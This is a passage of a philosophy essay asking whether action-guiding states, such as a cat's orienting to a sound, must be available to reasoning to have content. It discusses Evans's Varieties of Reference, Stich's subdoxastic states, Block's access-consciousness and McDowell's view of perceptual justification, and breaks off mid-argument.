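# Must internal states that guide action be available to reasoning in order to have content?

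## What is being asked when we ask whether a state has content?

Mental content is what a mental state represents as being so. When someone believes that the shop is shut, the content of the belief is that the shop is shut, and the belief is correct only if the shop is shut. Beliefs are the easy case, because people can usually think about what they believe, draw conclusions from it and put it into words. Many other internal states guide behaviour even though the person or animal cannot do any of these things with them. Philosophers of mind disagree about whether such states have content, and about when that content belongs to the whole person or animal and when it belongs only to a mechanism inside it. Much of the debate goes back to *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), by the Oxford philosopher Gareth Evans. The question now also arises for language models, whose answers can depend on internal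 activity that their own explanations leave out.

Most of the problem arises in a simple case. Something rustles to a cat's left, and the cat's head turns left. Some state in the cat's auditory system has registered the direction of the sound and, through its links with the neck muscles, turned the head. The cat may not think about the sound at all. Bermúdez and Macpherson report in *Nonconceptual Content and the Nature of Perceptual Experience* that Evans worked with examples of this kind, including rats that swim towards a sound.

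### Content and concepts

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Contents of Perception* compares the contents of a bucket, which are the things inside it, with the contents of a newspaper, which are what its stories convey. Content in the philosophical sense is like the newspaper's. When we ask whether a state inside a cat's head has content, we take for granted that the state exists and ask whether it represents the world as being a certain way.

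A state with content has a correctness condition, which is how the world must be for that content to be correct. The obvious candidate for the cat's state is that there is a sound to the left. Suppose the rustle came from the right but echoed off a wall, so that the state that normally occurs with sounds on the left occurred anyway and the cat turned the wrong way. If the state's content is that there is a sound to the left, the state was incorrect.

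Something can mislead without being incorrect. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a car in the driveway may mislead someone into thinking that the neighbour is at home, but the car is not incorrect about anything. So anyone who ascribes content to the cat's state must explain why the state itself was wrong in the echo case, and was not just one link in a causal chain that ended in a useless movement. Not all states with content can be inaccurate. A desire for rain has content, but nobody calls it inaccurate when the day stays dry. The cat's state, if it has content, can be inaccurate in the way a belief can. Some philosophers hold that only judgements and beliefs can be correct or incorrect, which would exclude even conscious experience.

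A concept is a component of the contents that a thinker can judge and believe. The belief that the sound is on the left includes the concepts of sound and left, and nobody who lacks either concept can hold it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nonconceptual Mental Content* (2003) treats concepts as abstract parts of contents, not items in the head, although mastering a concept is a psychological achievement. This limits how we can describe a belief. If someone believes that his car is parked in the driveway, particle physics could describe the state of affairs that makes his belief true, but that description would misstate his belief, because he does not think of the car that way and may lack the concepts to do so.

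Nonconceptual content is content that a state can have even though its bearer lacks the concepts needed to specify it. An observer specifies the cat's state with the words "a sound to the left". The cat may have no concept of a sound, and no concept of left that it could apply in thought to a tree or a dog. If its state has the content all the same, the content is nonconceptual. There are also candidates in human perception. Someone may see that two paint chips differ slightly in shade while having only the concept red to apply to both. Some stages of early visual processing are candidates too, because theories describe them with technical concepts, such as that of a zero-crossing, that hardly any perceiver has heard of.

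Which states count as nonconceptual depends on what it takes to have a concept. If a creature has the concept of a sound as soon as it can tell sounds from other things and act on them appropriately, then the cat has it, and the case for calling its state nonconceptual is much weaker. Bermúdez and Macpherson require far more, holding that a concept-user must be able to give justifications, which takes language. The word "nonconceptual" is also ambiguous. It can mean that a creature may be in the state without having the relevant concepts, or that the state's content is of a different kind from a belief's. The definition above commits us only to the first claim, and philosophers disagree about whether the first implies the second.

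### The whole subject and its parts

In 1969, Daniel Dennett distinguished personal ascriptions, which concern the whole subject, from subpersonal ones, which concern a part or mechanism inside the subject. Drayson (2024), in *Personal/Subpersonal Distinction*, introduces the distinction with pairs of examples, such as a person recognising a painting and the fusiform gyrus, a region of the brain, which neuroscientists describe as recognising faces. The word "personal" suggests a rational adult whom others can hold responsible, and some philosophers use it that way. According to Drayson, most cognitive scientists use it for any individual or cognitive system and are willing to attribute personality traits to rats, so this wider sense also covers cats.

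It is harder to say what makes an ascription personal. Requiring conscious awareness would exclude too much. Someone who has never considered the matter may still believe that oranges are not green, and most English speakers put "cute old purple house" in the right order without being aware that they have this ability. Another test is integration, meaning that the state or capacity fits into the subject's behaviour in the right way. For example, a person asked to pick out only green fruit leaves the oranges alone. This test handles both the belief and the word-order ability, but it leaves open how much integration is enough and whether reflexes count. This makes the cat a difficult case, because turning towards a noise is very close to a reflex.

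"Subpersonal" and "nonconceptual" do not mean "unconscious". A person's belief that the earth goes round the sun is unconscious most of the time, but it is still the person's belief, and having it requires the concepts of the earth and the sun.

### Four questions about one state

The question whether an action-guiding state must be available to reasoning in order to have content contains several others. One, about content alone, is whether the cat's state has a correctness condition or merely causes a movement. If it has a correctness condition, a further question is whose content it is. Perhaps the cat registers that there is a sound to its left, or perhaps a circuit in its brain does and the cat as a whole does not.

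A further question is whether there is anything it is like for the cat to be in its state. If there is, the state is what Block (1995), in *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*, calls phenomenally conscious. He remarks that hearing a sound as coming from the left is not like hearing one as coming from the right. The final question is whether the cat acts for a reason. A tap below the kneecap causes the leg to kick, but it is nobody's reason for kicking. A motivating reason is the consideration for which an agent acts, while a normative reason counts in favour of acting, whether or not anyone acts on it. A fox in the leaves, for example, might be a normative reason for the cat to turn round. So we can ask whether the cat turned for the reason that there was a sound to its left, or whether the state merely caused its head to turn.

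One can consistently hold that the state has content while denying that the cat experiences the sound or turns its head for a reason. Suppose that the state occurs when there is a sound to the left, that it turns the head left, and that nothing else the cat does depends on it. Suppose too that the cat is half asleep and is not aware of the sound in any way. One might still hold that the state is correct when the sound is on the left and incorrect when an echo has triggered it instead, because the state's function is to guide the head towards sounds. The content would then belong to a mechanism in the auditory system, and the cat would no more have turned for a reason than a leg kicks for a reason in a reflex.

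The description is consistent, though it may be false of every actual cat or rest on a mistaken theory of content. So anyone who thinks that answering no to one of these questions requires answering no to the question about content has to argue for the connection. Evans, for example, accepted that states of this general sort can have content, but denied that they were conscious experiences unless they also provided input to a system that thinks and reasons.

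Other combinations of answers are possible. The belief about oranges has content, belongs to the person and can serve as a reason for passing over a piece of fruit, but it is not a conscious experience. A person may consciously hear a faint hum on the left and never act on it.

### Three senses of "available to reasoning"

"Available" is as ambiguous as "content". In one sense, a state is available to reasoning when it can affect many different inferences and plans. We can call this inferential reach. Suppose the cat wants to reach its bowl and has learned to expect the neighbour's dog when it hears leaves rustle, so it goes round by the right. On another day, the same sort of rustle sends it up a tree or makes it wait. In each case, the registered direction combines with whatever else the cat has learned and wants. Inferential reach comes in degrees, and a state is inferentially isolated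 when it has very little, because it can affect only a narrow range of other states.

In *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, the philosopher Stephen Stich used the term "subdoxastic" for the many information-bearing states that people rely on in forming beliefs but that are not themselves beliefs. He argued that, unlike beliefs, these states are inaccessible to consciousness and inferentially isolated. The usual example is the unconscious grasp of syntactic rules that linguists credit to ordinary speakers. The states that embody these rules help a speaker understand sentences, but they do not combine with the speaker's beliefs to yield new conclusions.

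In another sense, a content is available when the subject can form a judgement with that content. This requires her to have the relevant concepts, which inferential reach does not seem to require. The judgement must also come from the state in the right way. Someone might notice her own head turning and conclude that there must have been a sound on the left. Her judgement has the same content as the auditory state that caused the movement, but she inferred it from the movement, and the state itself may still be isolated from her reasoning.

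Conversely, a content can be available for judgement but play almost no part in a person's reasoning. A later discussion that shares Stich's title, *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, describes an imagined person whose mental representation of a principle of syntax is accessible to consciousness. She is disposed to judge that the principle holds, and she believes that if it holds, Chomsky is mistaken, but she is not disposed to infer that Chomsky is mistaken.

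Lastly, a content may be available in the sense that the subject can report it in words. This covers two abilities, reporting on the world ("there was a sound on the left") and the harder one of reporting on one's own states and what they caused ("I turned because I heard a sound on the left").

Block combined versions of these ideas in a single definition. A state is access-conscious, in his term, if its content is poised for use as a premise in reasoning, for the rational control of action and for the rational control of speech. Stoljar's *In Praise of Poise* explains that to be poised for something in Block's sense is to be disposed to do it in a certain way, so a state can be access-conscious even when the subject is not using it. Block thought the three conditions jointly sufficient but not all necessary, and he gave control of speech the least weight because he wanted to allow that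 chimpanzees have access-conscious states.

That exemption is sound. To report a content, a creature needs a language, words for that content, and a working route from the state to the systems that produce speech. A state can affect many kinds of inference and planning even when one of these is missing. A chimpanzee has no words for what it knows about where the fruit is, but that knowledge may still shape which path it takes and whether it waits for a rival to leave. An English speaker usually can't state the rule behind the word order in "cute old purple house", and in her case the state responsible may well be isolated. An observer therefore can't tell from silence alone whether a state is wide-reaching or isolated. The best evidence of reach is whether the same information shows up in many different tasks. Block grants that reportability is often the best practical guide to access, which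 seems right for adult humans, who have the words and are generally willing to use them.

### The Generality Constraint

Forming a judgement requires concepts, and Evans's Generality Constraint sets a condition on having thoughts built out of them. It holds that anyone who can think that *a* is *F* and that *b* is *G* can also think that *a* is *G* and that *b* is *F*. For example, someone who can think that the dog is hungry and that the cat is asleep can also think that the dog is asleep and that the cat is hungry. If she could not think the second pair of thoughts, she would not really be thinking the first pair.

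This idea rests on a view of a thought as the joint exercise of two separable abilities. To think that the dog is hungry, a person uses her ability to think of the dog, which she could also use to think that it is old or asleep, and her grasp of what it is to be hungry, which she could also apply to the cat.

The generality constraint can be read in several ways. Clapp and Duhau, in *Varieties of the generality constraint*, point out that anyone who uses it must decide what kind of ability it requires, what it is to entertain a thought, and which recombinations the thinker must be able to manage. Evans limited the constraint to predicates that suit their subjects, which left room to deny that a person who can think that two is prime must also be able to think that Caesar is prime. He also conceded that actual human thought may only approximate to the constraint. Normal humans may fail it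 if it is read strictly on every point, but reading it loosely on every point makes it close to trivial.

On most readings the cat's state does not meet the constraint. It registers the direction of a sound, but nothing in the story enables the cat to use the same ability to represent that its bowl is on the left, or that the sound was on the left yesterday. Clapp and Duhau attribute to Elisabeth Camp the proposal that the required ability includes being able to have the thought independently of any particular stimulus. The cat's state occurs only when a sound, or something the ear cannot distinguish from one, triggers it. This counts against calling the state a thought, but not by itself against its having content, because the constraint applies to thoughts, and whether every state with content must meet it is a separate question.

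The constraint also doesn't measure how widely a state can figure in inference. A signal of low blood sugar may affect nearly everything an animal does, including how far it travels and what risks it takes, and still have no parts that the animal could recombine into anything else.

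## What exactly did Evans require?

In *The Varieties of Reference*, Evans (1982) set out to explain how people can think about particular things, such as a ball in front of them or a man they met years ago. He discussed perception because many such thoughts depend on it. His remarks on content and consciousness are brief and scattered over three chapters. One describes how people and animals take in information, another discusses what it takes to hear where a sound comes from, and a third explains how people know what they are perceiving. The reasoning requirement appears in the discussion of sound and takes up about two pages.

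An interpretation of those pages that rests on a single word is not worth much, because Evans may not have chosen that word, or might have changed it later. He died in August 1980, before he could finish the book, and the philosopher John McDowell prepared it for publication. According to McDowell's preface, Evans intended to radically revise the sixth chapter, which contains the reasoning requirement, and the seventh, which contains the account of perceptual judgement. McDowell added a good deal to both from Evans's 1980 lectures, and throughout the book he reworded sentences for clarity without marking where.

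### Information and belief

Evans used the term "informational system" for perception, memory and the ability to learn from what other people say. Each puts a person into states with content, such as seeming to see a red ball or seeming to remember a clown at a childhood party. Evans rejected the approach of explaining perceptual states as inclinations to believe something, which Bermúdez and Macpherson illustrate with David Armstrong's work. One of his reasons was that perceptual content does not depend on belief. Someone who has measured two lines and knows they are equal may still see one as longer.

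A defender of the belief approach can answer that the perceiver is still inclined to believe that one line is longer, but that her knowledge stops her from believing it. But Evans also thought that the approach gets the order of explanation wrong. Belief involves judgement and reasons, whereas perception and memory are more primitive, and humans share them with other animals. He therefore treated being in an informational state with a certain content as a basic notion and did not define it in terms of belief or anything else.

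Evans allowed for a creature to be in informational states without believing anything. If perceptual content were instead an inclination to believe, the cat that turns towards a rustle could be in a state with perceptual content only if it could form beliefs.

To show what informational content is like, he used a photograph of a red ball on top of a yellow square. He wrote its content as an open sentence, which has variables where names would otherwise go:

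Red(*x*) & Ball(*x*) & Yellow(*y*) & Square(*y*) & On Top Of(*x*, *y*)

The formula names no particular ball or square, and a photograph of another red ball on another yellow square could have exactly the same content. Still, this photograph is of only one of the two balls. Evans explained why in terms of how the camera produced it. He held that a photograph is *of* the objects we have to compare it with to judge how accurately the camera worked on that occasion.

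Grush (2018), in *Understanding Evans*, defends this account against the philosopher Tyler Burge, who argued in 2010 that it is incoherent. Burge objected that if we must check a content against one particular ball, something in the content must represent that ball, and nothing in an open sentence does. Grush replies that Burge confuses the accuracy of a content with the accuracy of the mechanism that produced it. He imagines a witness who sees one gangster hand loot to another but testifies only that X handed the loot to Y. The testimony is true of many such events, but to find out whether he is a good witness, we have to compare it with the event he saw.

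The reply works, and it also helps with the cat. Suppose that when the echo of the rustle on the right makes the cat turn left, something else happens to be rustling on the left, too faintly for the cat to hear. There is then a sound to the left, as the state's content requires, but the cat's hearing has still gone wrong because the sound that produced the state was on the right. A state can therefore meet its correctness condition by luck, so we need to know its causal history to tell whether perception has gone well.

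Evans thought that to think about an object, a person must be able to distinguish it from all others, for example by locating it or by recognising it when it turns up again. He did not think that receiving information from the object was enough. Someone with only the vaguest memory of a clown may be unable to think about that man, even though the memory is of him.

### How a sound comes to have a direction

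Evans needed to explain what gives a state content for the animal that is in it, and he worked out an explanation for the direction of sounds. A sound on the left reaches the left ear slightly sooner than the right, so some complex property of the input from the two ears varies with the sound's direction. An observer who knew how it varied could work out where the sound was, so the input contains spatial information in a loose sense. This is not enough for it to contain spatial information in the strict sense, because the direction may still have no significance for the animal, just as a photograph has none for the camera that took it.

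Evans held that auditory input has spatial content for an organism only when it affects the organism's spatial behaviour in a way that is presumably to the organism's advantage, as when a rat swims towards a sound. Merely telling inputs apart is not enough. Suppose a rat has learned to press one lever when it hears a sound from the left and another when it hears a sound from the right, but neither sound affects where it turns, walks or swims. This rat can tell the sounds apart, but it could have learned to do the same with two smells.

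The directions are egocentric, meaning that they are relative to the animal's own body, such as left and right, up and down, in front and behind. Smith, in *Thought, Reference, and Experience*, a review of a 2005 collection of essays on Evans, explains that Evans identified egocentric space with the space in which a creature acts. No direction is tied to a single movement. A hungry cat may run towards a rustle and a frightened one away from it, but where each runs depends on where the rustle was.

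A creature with no concepts could meet this condition, so Evans accepted what the philosopher Christopher Peacocke later named the autonomy thesis, the claim that such a creature can be in states with nonconceptual content. On this account, a state that guides action can have content without being available to reasoning, because its link with behaviour supplies the content. Anyone who cites Evans for the view that content itself depends on reasoning attributes to him a stronger claim than he made.

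### From part of the brain to the person

Evans denied that every informational state with spatial content is a conscious experience. He wrote that evolution could have produced organisms with advantageous links between input and behaviour "long before it had provided us with a conscious subject of experience". His human example was blindsight, in which people respond correctly to things they say they cannot see.

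Evans thought such cases lack a further link. In his view, input gives rise to conscious experience when it affects behaviour and also "serves as the input to a thinking, concept-applying and reasoning system", so that what the subject thinks, plans and decides depends systematically on it. He added that when this link is in place, the person, and not just some part of the brain, has the information.

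The reasoning requirement is thus a condition both on a state's being a conscious experience and on the subject's having the information that the state carries. A person can have information without a conscious experience of it, as with the unconscious belief that oranges are not green, which is still the person's own. Evans was writing only about perceptual input, where he thought a single link to reasoning accounts for both.

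The dependence has to be systematic. If a rustle wakes a sleeper and she starts thinking about breakfast, her thoughts depend on the sound but not on its direction. Information about the direction reaches her thinking only if a sound from the other side would have led her to think or plan something different. That information must also come from the auditory state itself, and not be inferred from the turning of her head.

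Evans said explicitly that the thoughts need not have the same content as the state. A subject can hear a sound as being on the right without having the concept of right, and the content of a conscious experience need not be conceptual. But the subject must exercise some concepts and have some thoughts, and the content of those thoughts must depend systematically on the input. Suppose a small child has the concepts of a dog and of hiding but not the concept of left. A rustle on her left makes her think that the dog is coming, and she hides behind the sofa. If the rustle had come from the other side, she would have hidden behind the curtain. Her plan depends on the direction of the sound, so she meets Evans's condition. McDowell, who edited Evans's book, later defended a much stronger view, on which experience itself has conceptual content, but we should not attribute that view to Evans.

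Whether the cat meets the condition depends on what concepts are. When a rustle leads the cat to take another route to its bowl, or to wait, its behaviour looks planned, and the plan varies with the direction of the sound. But the system that does the planning must also apply concepts, and Evans's Generality Constraint requires those concepts to be recombinable. Bermúdez and Macpherson take Evans to exclude most animals, if not all, from having experiences. On their own theory, only language users have concepts, and if we add that premise to Evans's condition, no other animal meets it. Someone who credits cats with simple, recombinable concepts of dogs, food and places could accept the reasoning requirement and still allow that cats have experiences.

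### Experience and judgement

In the chapter on self-identification, Evans described how a perceiver gets from an informational state to a judgement. The informational state has nonconceptual content. When she judges, she applies concepts and enters a different kind of state, one with conceptual content. The judgement is based on the informational state but is not about it. For example, a woman looking at a table can judge that there is a cup on it without thinking about her visual state.

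If she wants to know how things seem to her, she uses the same skills again. She asks what she would judge about her surroundings if she set aside everything she knows from other sources, and then puts "it seems to me as though" in front of the answer. With the two lines, she ignores the measurement, finds that she would judge one to be longer, and concludes that one seems longer. She never has to inspect an inner state in the way she inspects the lines. Smith reports that Peacocke objected to Evans's account of self-ascription and proposed instead that a person who sees that there is a cup on the table can move directly from seeing it to judging "I see that there is a cup on the table".

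The reasoning requirement therefore does not include judgements about one's own experience. A creature could meet it by thinking only about things like cups and dogs.

The chapter also helps clarify whether the subject must actually be having thoughts that depend on the input or need only be able to have them, which the earlier passage leaves open. Evans's talk of exercising concepts suggests that she must be having them. That would be a strict condition, since someone absorbed in a book may hear the hum of a refrigerator although none of her thoughts depends on it. In the later chapter, Evans described states that get their content from evolutionarily older connections with the motor system and also provide input to the system that uses concepts, and he called the information in them "accessible" to the subject. If accessibility is enough, the absorbed reader can hear the hum without thinking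 about it. This condition is more plausible, though the text does not rule out the stricter one.

### Is the position stable?

Bermúdez and Macpherson call Evans's position "inherently unstable" because they think it combines two incompatible outlooks. One is naturalist. Evans explained the content of informational states through causal links and useful behaviour, and he explained even a person's way of thinking about an object through practical abilities, such as keeping track of it or finding the way to it. These abilities do not seem to require language or reasoning. The other outlook goes back to Kant, and they think Evans inherited it from the Oxford philosopher P. F. Strawson. It holds that consciousness requires self-consciousness and awareness of an objective world, and that reasoning persons stand apart from the rest of nature. Bermúdez and Macpherson conclude that Evans should have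 given up the restriction on who can have experiences.

They propose instead that perceptual information becomes experience when it presents the world in a way that lets it help start and control action. Seeing a cup as within reach, for example, involves seeing where it is in relation to one's own body, which one needs to know in order to pick it up. They concede that this account is incomplete, because sleepwalkers can find their way around and have even driven cars, apparently without being conscious of what they were doing. So they suggest, as a programme for further work, that a perceiver's states must also be integrated over time into a single point of view. A sleepwalker's states are not integrated in this way with the rest of her mental life.

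The concession weakens their charge against Evans. On their account too, a state can have nonconceptual content and guide complex behaviour without being an experience, and a further condition must be met for it to be one. If that position is consistent in their theory, it is also consistent in his. Evans would have contradicted himself only if his account of content implied that every state with such content is an experience, which it does not. Their actual disagreement with Evans is about whether the further condition has to mention concepts.

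Throughout the rest of his work, Evans likewise described how a creature comes by some information and then asked what else it must be able to do with that information before we can credit it with a thought, a belief or an experience. As Grush explains, Evans held that a causal link with an object is necessary for many thoughts about it but not sufficient, because the thinker must also be able to tell the object apart from others. In a 1981 paper on tacit knowledge, Evans distinguished beliefs from states that serve only a single purpose. The abilities that Bermúdez and Macpherson count as naturalist therefore support thoughts only in a creature that meets Evans's other conditions, including the Generality Constraint.

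A harder question for Evans is whether the behavioural link gives content to the whole organism or only to part of its brain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that he was not always clear whether he meant nonconceptual content to be personal or subpersonal. He wrote that auditory input acquires spatial content "for an organism", but he also implied that, without the link to reasoning, only a part of the brain has the information. The best way to reconcile these claims is to say that the whole organism's behaviour fixes what the state represents, but the subject has the information only when she can use it in thought. This has an odd result. If rats do not reason with concepts, then a rat can swim to a sound even though only something in its brain, and not the rat itself, has the information about where the sound is.

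John Campbell's *Information-processing, phenomenal consciousness and Molyneux's question* (2005) criticises Evans on different grounds. In this paper on a question that William Molyneux put to John Locke, Campbell asks how people can have a single set of shape concepts when seeing a cube and feeling one are such different experiences. Evans's answer was that sight and touch have the same spatial content because both guide action in the same behavioural space. Smith reports that Campbell accepts that we have just one set of spatial concepts, but objects that Evans's argument reduces spatial properties to possibilities for action, although those possibilities depend on the spatial properties. A ball's roundness, for instance, explains why it can roll and does not consist in its ability to roll.

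Campbell's other objection is that Evans conflated the content of conscious experience with the content of subpersonal states. The systems for sight and touch may encode the same shape in quite different ways. Even if their states carry the same information, the person may not be able to tell that they do once the information becomes conscious. If she can sensibly wonder whether the shape she feels is the shape she sees, then by the standard Campbell applies she is thinking of it under two concepts. Shared nonconceptual content is therefore not enough to explain how sight and touch yield a single concept.

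The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also cites Campbell for the interpretation that Evans's nonconceptual states are unconscious until the subject applies her concepts to them. On this reading, Evans meant something very different from most later philosophers, who use the notion mainly for conscious perception. The reading is right about states that are linked only to behaviour. It is misleading if it suggests that each perception starts as an unconscious state and then has its nonconceptual content replaced by conceptual content. Evans was writing about evolution when he said that useful links existed "long before" conscious subjects. He also allowed that when information becomes available to reasoning, the resulting conscious experience can keep content for which the subject has no matching concept.

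So Campbell's complaint still has some force, because sending the same information to one more system does not obviously explain why having that information should feel like anything. Block warns that people often conflate phenomenal consciousness with access-consciousness. If Evans meant access-consciousness, his requirement is close to a definition, and few would dispute it. If he meant phenomenal consciousness, he needed an argument that it depends on access.

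The idea that only conceptual states can take part in reasoning also threatens the consistency of Evans's view. If it were true, an informational state could cause a judgement but could not give the subject a reason for it, and it would be hard to see how the state could provide input to a reasoning system. Heck (2007), in *Are There Different Kinds of Content?*, rejects the idea and holds that beliefs and perceptions can be rationally related even when the perceptions have nonconceptual content. If something like this is true, as Evans needs it to be, he can consistently hold that behaviour supplies the content, that access to reasoning makes it the person's own, and that it remains nonconceptual throughout.

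The requirement could be consistent and still be false, and Evans's argument for it is thin. He appealed to the intuition that our ordinary concept of a subject of experience requires the subject to have thoughts. Bermúdez and Macpherson reply that common sense distinguishes thinking from sentience and seems to allow one without the other. They add that the argument works only if "thoughts" means thoughts composed of concepts. But an animal that uses what it perceives to work out how to get what it wants is thinking in a perfectly good sense, and they see no reason to suppose that it needs concepts to do so.

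Their appeal to optical illusions is less successful. They suggest that illusions are a problem for the requirement because illusions are cognitively impenetrable, meaning that knowing the truth does not change how things look. But Evans's requirement concerns the influence of perception on thought, not the influence of belief on perception. The woman who knows the lines are equal can still think about how unequal they look, and may decide to measure them again. The objection to the appeal to intuition does not have this fault. If ordinary usage allows experience without concepts, a defender of Evans has to show why using concepts should matter to whether a creature is a subject at all.

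## Why tie content to reasoning?

In a 1981 paper on language, Evans said more about what concepts do for a thinker, although he was explaining belief, not experience. Other philosophers have linked content to reasoning by considering how perception justifies judgements, or how an animal differs from the mechanisms inside it. These arguments are stronger than the appeal to intuition, but they support different conclusions, and some are not about content.

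### One belief, many uses

Suppose a food makes a rat sick, and the rat then avoids it. A person who believes the food is poisonous will usually avoid it too. Evans (1981), in *Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge*, argued that the two states are very different. The rat's state only leads it to avoid the food. The person might also keep others away from the food, serve it to an enemy or use it to kill himself. If he thinks small doses build up immunity, he might eat a little every day. Evans concluded that a belief must be "at the service of many distinct projects", and that the believer's other beliefs affect what it contributes to each project.

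He linked this to concepts by considering what such flexible use requires. A believer has to appreciate what follows from his belief and what would support it. The principles he reasons by are never specific to one set of propositions. If he can infer that it would be dangerous to serve these mushrooms because they are poisonous, he can draw the same inference about some berries. Evans took this general ability to be what people mean by mastery of a concept, in this case the concept of poison. The argument runs as follows:

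1. A belief can combine with indefinitely many other beliefs and desires to produce different inferences and actions.
2. Combining in this way depends on general inferential abilities, and to have these abilities is to have concepts.
3. Inferentially isolated states do not combine in this way.
4. So inferentially isolated states are not beliefs, and a creature can be in them without having the concepts that we use to describe them.

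To get from this conclusion to the claim that isolated states lack content, we would need the further premise that only beliefs, or states that combine as beliefs do, have content. Evans did not accept this premise, because he held that links with behaviour can give perceptual states their content.

Evans's main example of isolated states was a speaker's tacit knowledge of a language. He imagined a language with ten names and ten predicates, and so a hundred possible sentences. One theory of what the sentences mean has a hundred axioms, one for each sentence. Another has twenty-one: ten for what the names denote, ten for what the predicates apply to, and one for how names and predicates combine. Both theories assign the same meanings to all the sentences, but Evans thought that evidence could show which one a speaker tacitly knows. Suppose she understands every sentence made from five of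 the names and five of the predicates, and then learns a sixth name by hearing it with two of those predicates. If she immediately understands it with the other three as well, she probably has a separate state for each word. Brain damage could also provide evidence of this, if it left her unable to understand any sentence containing a certain name.

On this account, the speaker has twenty states, two of which help explain her understanding of any given sentence. The states combine freely with one another, but Evans held that they serve only speaking and understanding. They do not interact with her other beliefs, and she need not have the concepts that appear in the theory, such as denotation. So the parts of a system can recombine even when the system as a whole is inferentially isolated.

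Waights Hickman disputes Evans's example in *(Implicit) Knowledge, reasons, and semantic understanding*. She holds that speakers can rationally access their knowledge of semantic facts and principles, and that this knowledge constitutes their competence. If she is right, Evans was wrong to treat this knowledge as isolated, but his argument could still apply to other states, such as those in early vision.

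Stich discusses experiments in which Béla Julesz showed each of a person's eyes a 100-by-100 grid of random black and white dots. When the two patterns were identical, people saw no depth. When Julesz shifted a section of one pattern sideways, that section appeared in front of the rest or behind it, and people could not say why. Presumably some state in the visual system registers how far the section has shifted. Stich compares this state with a belief that the dots are offset. Someone could acquire the belief from a trustworthy colleague or by reading an instrument, and with suitable further beliefs she could infer almost anything from it. The visual state leads directly to only a few beliefs, mostly about apparent depth, and probably no belief can produce it by inference.

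Inaccessibility to consciousness, the other mark of subdoxastic states, is less reliable. Eckhard Hess showed men two almost identical photographs of a girl, one with her pupils enlarged. The men found her more attractive in that one but generally could not say how the photographs differed. Stich concedes that some of them might have noticed the pupils if asked. He still resists calling the original state a belief, mainly because it is isolated from inference. Someone who believes that both the pupils and the earlobes are larger in one photograph may infer that several features have changed. A man who believes only that the earlobes are larger is unlikely to infer this, even if his visual system has registered the pupils.

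Stich thought that isolated states could still have content. Gilbert Harman had argued that perception involves inference all the way from the stimulation of the retina, and that this stimulation must therefore consist of beliefs, since only beliefs take part in inference. Because most perceivers know nothing about their retinas, Harman had trouble saying what those beliefs are, and he suggested that their contents might be impossible to express in words. Stich rejected the assumption that only beliefs take part in inference, so he could assign "quite ordinary contents" to subdoxastic states, such as that one dot is offset from another, without implying that the perceiver believes them.

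Stich's account of representation gives belief a special place. He holds that a state represents that *p* if it resembles the belief that *p* in its usual causes, its inferential role or its other effects. How close the resemblance must be depends on the theorist's project. An inferentially isolated state resembles a belief less than an integrated one does, but similar causes and effects may be enough, so Stich does not require a large inferential role. The disadvantage is that whether a state represents anything seems to depend partly on what theorists find useful.

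Martin Davies (1989) looked for a single principle behind Stich's two marks, an attempt Skidelsky (2007) examines in *La distinción doxástico-subdoxástico*. Davies used the Generality Constraint to separate beliefs from subdoxastic states, because he thought the test should be whether the subject can think the content, which requires her to have the relevant concepts. He rejected access to consciousness, as people ordinarily understand it, because some beliefs are unconscious and people can reason well from "if *p* then *q*" and "*p*" to "*q*" without being able to state the rule they follow.

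Suppose someone thinks that the moon is bright while a state in her visual system represents a patch of dots as having a certain offset. She may be unable to think that the moon has that offset, because she lacks the concept, and her visual system may contain no information about the moon. Her thoughts and visual states therefore do not jointly meet the constraint. Her visual states might meet it among themselves, as the twenty states in Evans's imaginary language seem to, but for Davies this would be an accident of how the system works, whereas a thinker has to meet it to have thoughts at all. Skidelsky notes that Davies, like Stich, held that both kinds of state have content. Davies was distinguishing conceptual from nonconceptual content.

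We could extend the argument from belief to content using an idea from Wright's *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?* (1986). Wright argues that saying the rat believes the food is poisonous adds nothing to saying that the food once made the rat sick and that the rat now avoids it. He makes a similar objection to Evans. We could list what each of the hundred sentences means and add that the same brain state helps to explain the speaker's competence with every sentence containing a given name. Wright asks why we need axioms about what names denote if we only want to describe the causes of her competence. More generally, one might argue that content has no place in explaining a state's effects when we can explain them fully without it.

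This principle is reasonable, and it may exclude the rat's state. But it does not exclude every isolated state, because a state can be isolated from a person's beliefs and still play a complicated role inside a subsystem. Stich lists perspective, size, surface texture, occlusion and the offset between the two eyes' images among the factors that affect judgements of depth. These factors are physically very different, but they all affect the same judgements because they are all evidence of distance. We lose this explanation if we leave out what the states represent, even though the perceiver cannot reason with most of the information.

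The principle also gives no sharp boundary. Wright imagines a rat that moves the poisoned food to an aggressor's feeding place, keeps its young away from the food and puts some in an experimenter's tea. Each added behaviour makes it more natural to say that the rat believes the food is poisonous, but none is obviously the point at which the belief begins.

Wright judges how integrated a piece of knowledge is by whether the behaviour it explains varies with the person's other beliefs and desires, which is a better measure than counting its uses. This is a reply to Campbell's objection that knowing the plot of *Bleak House* serves rather few projects. Depending on their other beliefs and desires, someone who knows the plot can recount it accurately, lie about it, deny it sarcastically or say nothing.

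Even beliefs sometimes fail to combine in inference. Skidelsky discusses an example from Mark Richard in which someone believes that there will be trouble if Twain is asleep and that Clemens is asleep. She does not infer that there will be trouble, because she does not know that Twain is Clemens, but both states are still beliefs. Richard suggests that subdoxastic states may similarly fail to combine with beliefs because they represent things in a different format. He also points out that whether subdoxastic states are isolated from beliefs depends on what counts as an inference. If any chain of causes counts, a grammatical state can lead to a belief about what someone has said, and from there to beliefs about nearly anything.

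Integration comes in degrees, so it would be odd if a state needed a certain degree of it to have a correctness condition. Suppose the rat learns to bury the food as well as avoid it. Its state now has one more use, but that is no reason to think the state has only now become capable of being correct or incorrect. Extra uses could still make its content more definite. If the rat only avoids the food, its behaviour does not settle whether its state represents the food as poisonous, as bad-tasting or simply as something to leave alone. If it also fed the food to its rivals, "poisonous" would fit better. Integration may therefore help determine *what* a state represents, even if a state can represent something without it.

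### Perception as a source of reasons

John McDowell's argument in *Mind and World* (1994) concerns justification. When a woman sees a yellow cup and judges that it is yellow, what she sees seems to be her reason for the judgement, and not merely its cause. McDowell distinguished justifications from excuses. If a tornado drops someone in a town from which the authorities have banished her, nobody can blame her for being there, but the tornado has not given her a right to be there. He thought that if experience only caused our beliefs, it would at most excuse them in the same way. His argument can be put like this:

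1. Perceptual experience gives a thinker reasons for her judgements.
2. A state can give her a reason for a judgement only if its content is conceptual, because only what is conceptual can stand in rational relations to judgement.
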